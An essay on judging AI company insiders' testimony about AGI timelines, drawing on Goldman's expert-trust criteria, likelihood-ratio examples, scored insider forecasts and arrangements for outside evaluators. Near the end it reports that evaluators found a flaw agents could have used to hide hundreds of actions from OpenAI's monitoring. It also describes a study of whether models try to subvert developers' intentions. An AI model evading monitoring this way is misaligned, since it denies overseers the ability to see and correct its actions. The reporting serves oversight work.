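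An employee who says that a confidential result raised her probability estimate from 20% to 50% tells listeners how strong she found the evidence (a likelihood ratio of 4) without revealing any details of the result.

### Ten reports and ten echoes

Take a listener who gives short AGI timelines a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. An employee of an AI company tells him that what she has seen there alarms her. He thinks that 48% of employees in her position would say this if short timelines were right and 30% would say it if they were wrong, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

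1/4 × 1.6 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%

If ten employees tell him the same thing and each reached her view independently, he multiplies by 1.6 ten times:

1/4 × 1.6^10 ≈ 27.5, a probability of about 96%

But if nine of them are merely repeating what the tenth told them, he should stay at 29%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved this in a paper about how laypeople should choose between experts (Goldman (2001), *Experts*). For two speakers, the combined ratio is

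ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree with his guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who copies the guru only 80% of the time, if he does so equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong. A speaker's agreement adds weight only if he is less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one.

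Goldman describes two ways a second speaker can meet that condition. She may have reached her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment. Or she may have heard the first speaker's reasons, looked for flaws he had not considered, and agreed only after finding none. For example, a colleague adds evidence by rerunning an impressive demonstration on her own tasks, but not by just forwarding the video.

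Reports from inside a company will often fall between the two extremes. Suppose five of the ten employees watched one unreleased model at work, the other five watched another, and none of them added any judgment of her own. Their reports are then worth two independent ones:

1/4 × 1.6^2 = 0.64, a probability of about 39%

The listener also needs to know how he came to hear from these ten. In a company of 1,000 people, the percentages above imply 480 alarmed employees if short timelines are right and 300 if they are wrong. A journalist who wanted to quote ten alarmed employees would find them in either case. The listener can reach 96% only if someone picked ten employees at random and all ten were alarmed.

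Some statements carry little information because people would make them whether or not they were true. An executive who is raising money might have a 95% chance of predicting early AGI if it is near and a 90% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is about 1.06, which raises a listener's probability that AGI is near from 20% to only 21%. If the same executive told investors that progress had stalled, the listener should give that statement much more weight. If the chance of the executive saying so is 2% when AGI is near and 8% when it isn't, the ratio is one quarter, and the listener's probability falls from 20% to about 6%. The listener should first check for a less obvious motive, because an admission that hurts one part of a business may help another.

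### Choosing between insiders who disagree

Goldman argued that a layperson can have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's, even though he usually can't have those reasons himself. Goldman was disagreeing with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. He listed five sources of such grounds: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified third parties think of each one, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

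A layperson can learn from an argument without being able to check its premises. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce. Comparing rebuttals helps with the public part of the dispute about timelines, where a listener can see how well Kokotajlo and Erdil answer each other on whether AI research will accelerate itself. It doesn't help the listener judge the claim of the Anthropic employee who told Patel that he couldn't talk about his evidence, because nobody could raise an objection to it.

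Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence if they drew their views from the same sources. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows of no connection between experts may treat them as independent. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field very often share influences, and that laypeople can know this. People who work in the same office and read the same internal results share even more. Agreement among several employees of rival companies who used different models would be better evidence than agreement among a larger number at one company, though many employees of rival companies will still have read the same essays about scaling.

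Third parties' opinions include formal credentials, which Goldman treats as agreement by the experts who award them. A job at a frontier developer shows that other experts thought the employee would be good at building models, but developers don't hire people for accurate forecasts of AGI. Cotra's decision to defer to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood is a more relevant recommendation because it concerned timelines.

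To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI employees' shares and jobs give them a comparable stake in what they report, and outsiders can easily find out about it. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole research community was more serious because it is harder for an outsider to detect. For example, a community may exaggerate its findings to win funding. AI companies could do this, and so could groups that raise money by warning about what the companies are building.

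Goldman thought past records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can sometimes check these records without expert knowledge, because a question that only experts can answer now may become easy for anyone to answer later. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 most people could only have guessed whether it would happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. If someone keeps getting such questions right, laypeople can infer that she has special knowledge even though they lack it. They can then give some trust to people she has trained or whose skill she vouches for.

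*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of this approach, points out that people can decide whom to believe in broadly two ways, by assessing the issue themselves or by assessing the people who testify. Goldman chose the second because a novice has little hope of settling a technical question alone. An outsider interested in AI is often better placed than Goldman's novice. He can't judge a company's next training run, but he can give a public model ten of his own tasks and see whether an insider described it correctly. If she did, he has some reason to trust what she says about a model he can't use.

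### The argument against deferring to insiders

In late 2024 several news reports claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, said that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought this sudden reversal showed that insiders' forecasts had never been worth much. Their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* urged journalists, policymakers and AI researchers to stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology, especially its effects on society. Willison (2024), who uses the models every day, called it the most insightful essay about AI he had read in a long time.

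Staff at AI companies can see how unreleased models perform, but several companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models and methods. Narayanan and colleagues therefore estimate that insiders are at most a few months ahead in what they know, which they consider minor for a forecast three years ahead. They also recall that insiders used to hint at alarming private knowledge. When whistleblowers came forward, most were relying on the same speculation as everyone else about how safe the models were, though they revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

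They don't give much weight to technical skill either, because universities have as much of it as companies do and the trend lines behind most AI forecasts are too crude to require it. They think business and social conditions matter at least as much. For instance, how quickly self-driving cars spread depends partly on whether the public tolerates experiments on its roads. People with technical training tend to neglect these conditions and become overconfident.

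They weigh these weak reasons for trust against a strong reason for distrust, which is that insiders say what suits them commercially. Sutskever had good reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money. By late 2024 he was running a startup with far less capital than its rivals, so it helped him if investors believed that scale no longer decided who would win.

The part of this argument about a few months' advantage looks weaker now. A few months of extra data add little if AI improves at a steady pace, but they can matter a great deal for judging whether the pace has changed, which was the question in METR's study of Anthropic's unreleased models. If a forecaster misses such a change, their error will grow with each year of the forecast.

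The essay's own predictions support its thesis better. Narayanan and colleagues warned against declaring scaling dead, and said letting models spend more computation on each answer could bring rapid short-term gains. They had no inside information, and the gains Todd later recorded on FrontierMath are consistent with this prediction.

Their objections also apply mainly to forecasts. An employee who says that an unreleased model can work alone for a whole day is describing something she has watched, and an outsider has no other way to learn it. Her motives still matter, but her description is no less reliable because trend lines are crude or markets are unpredictable.

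### How insiders' dated predictions turned out

Narayanan and colleagues wanted someone to collect every prediction that prominent insiders had made about AI over ten years. Without such a collection, people argue from the cases they remember, and misses may be easier to remember than hits. They cite the industry's long overoptimism about self-driving cars. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan uses the case to argue that a job is a bundle of tasks and that AI automates tasks. A forecaster could be right that a model would read scans well and still be wrong that it would replace radiologists.

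The best-documented recent case is a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Some news coverage left out the "may". A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

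Seven months later, Amodei told the businessman Marc Benioff that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it applied to many teams, though not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the forecast had failed, even on the generous assumption that it concerned only Anthropic. Redwood thought AI wrote around 90% of the merged code (code that has become part of a shared program) on a minority of teams, and closer to 50% across the company. Counting scripts that were run once and discarded might bring the figure close to 90%, but few listeners would have thought Amodei was including them.

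An Anthropic employee had also told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood now considers plainly false. This was a claim about the present rather than a prediction, so even someone with direct experience of a company can evidently be wrong about what is happening there now, perhaps by assuming that other teams work like their own.

Redwood also estimated how much Amodei's missed prediction should count. It interpreted him as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and therefore a 35% chance of failure. Someone who had put the chance of failure at 75% gave the actual outcome about twice the probability he did, so the odds that their picture of AI progress was better than his should roughly double. Redwood thought its own sceptical view deserved a slightly larger update. A twofold change in the odds is notable, but far too small to justify dismissing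 a forecaster.

The forecast looked better after a year. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged on 13 March that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code, and probably more. The blogger who wrote it had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but he gives no count, so his judgment is also an impression. If he is right, Amodei was correct about the direction but several months too early. Redwood had guessed that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months to reach 90%.

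People still disagree about what the forecast meant. In a discussion thread titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, however poorly they track productivity. Redwood accepted lines as the measure but thought that even if AI really wrote 90% of them, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A reader of its analysis found that surprising and expected at least a fourfold gain, since engineers are supposed to check what they merge. A forecast can therefore come true without showing how close AI is to doing an engineer's job.

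In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that AI would probably do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). His prediction is hard to score because "development" could mean lines of code, hours or decisions, and outsiders can't see the project.

Outsiders should not simply add years to insiders' predictions and adopt the dates of more cautious experts. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel gave the median of 2050, found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was underestimating progress. Todd had found the same fault in most forecasters. Doing well on benchmarks is not the same as reaching AGI, so the panel may still be right about 2050. But a listener who rejected Amodei's predictions because they ran early, and adopted the panel's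 instead, might end up with dates that are too late.

### Conflicting testimony in 2026

Insiders publicly contradicted each other in 2026. Amodei said progress was getting faster, while Zuckerberg spoke of slower progress with agents. They run different companies and use different models, so each may have accurately described what he saw.

Amodei and Zuckerberg each made a statement that could hurt his company in one way and help it in another. In September Amodei called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That call could reduce his company's sales, so it is more informative than an optimistic remark to investors. But it also implies that Anthropic's models are extraordinarily powerful, and a general slowdown would restrain its competitors too. Zuckerberg's remark was awkward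 for a company spending heavily on AI, though a company whose agents lagged behind its rivals' would have reason to say that agents were slow everywhere. A listener might reasonably give each statement a ratio a little further from 1 than he would a sales pitch.

Employees were also giving testimony. Researchers who had voiced fears about existential threats from AI had left their jobs before Amodei's essay appeared. People who give up a well-paid job to say something are unlikely to be dishonest, but that doesn't make them good forecasters. Those who already feared AI when they joined are also probably the most likely to leave.

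The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* should count for more than one person's opinion but much less than its number of signatures might suggest, because colleagues who sign the same text have usually discussed it, and many will have seen the same results. Signatories may also disagree in ways a letter doesn't show. One may expect AGI within two years, while another gives it a 10% chance by 2030 and thinks that is enough to justify caution. Since people can want AI development to slow down without expecting AGI soon, outsiders interested in dates would learn more if each signatory had written down a probability.

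Silence is hard to interpret as well. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, outsiders can't assume that employees who stay silent have seen nothing alarming. Those employees might also be keeping quiet about evidence that progress is slower than their company claims.

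### Dated predictions

Redwood asked Anthropic and Amodei for more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria for judging them. It suggested forecasting which software engineering tasks AI would complete alone and how much AI would speed up Anthropic's engineers. With such forecasts, outsiders could build the kind of record Goldman recommends before AGI arrives. Checking the forecast about speed would require careful measurement, since developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

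People stop making checkable predictions if they are punished for every miss and never credited for being clear. Redwood worried that its own criticism would discourage such predictions, and promised to praise CEOs who made meaningful short-term forecasts. It was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than by the miss itself. It feared that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit it if its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 failed.

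The form of a statement also affects how far to trust it. Redwood puts little weight on Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts, but believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because the company has more ways of catching mistakes in them. METR's objection to Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 survey shows that a formal document can still contain errors, but outsiders could dispute the account because Anthropic had written down its claim and how it reached it.

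### Outside tests and embedded evaluators

When outsiders can't try a model themselves, an organisation with access can test it for them, as the UK government's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders who trust the institute's methods then don't have to rely on employees' impressions alone. But such a test covers only what the testers chose to examine.

Outsiders who test a finished model also can't learn how it was trained or how staff use it. OpenAI gave outsiders closer access from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have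 used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot therefore let the public rely on outside evaluators instead of OpenAI's staff, but those evaluators could share only part of what they had learned. That is still an improvement, because they had looked for weaknesses and had less reason than OpenAI's staff to play them down.

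In September Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at OpenAI. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By Goldman's test of interests, an evaluator who also sells services alongside the company is a weaker witness than one who doesn't, regardless of how competent its staff are.

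METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. On paper, Anthropic has less power to remove material under these terms than it had over METR's October assessment, when it could redact non-public information.

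METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier receive less information but can publish without its approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. A favourable report is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one, so readers should find out which terms applied before giving it weight.

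OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November to act as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone would notice.

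Those questions are about safety, and the answers may be of little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic bears on timelines much more directly. But the same access could also be used to check staff's claims about what unreleased models can do, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo specifically cover what employees say. Apollo may publish information from conversations with staff, such as an employee's impression of an unreleased model, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
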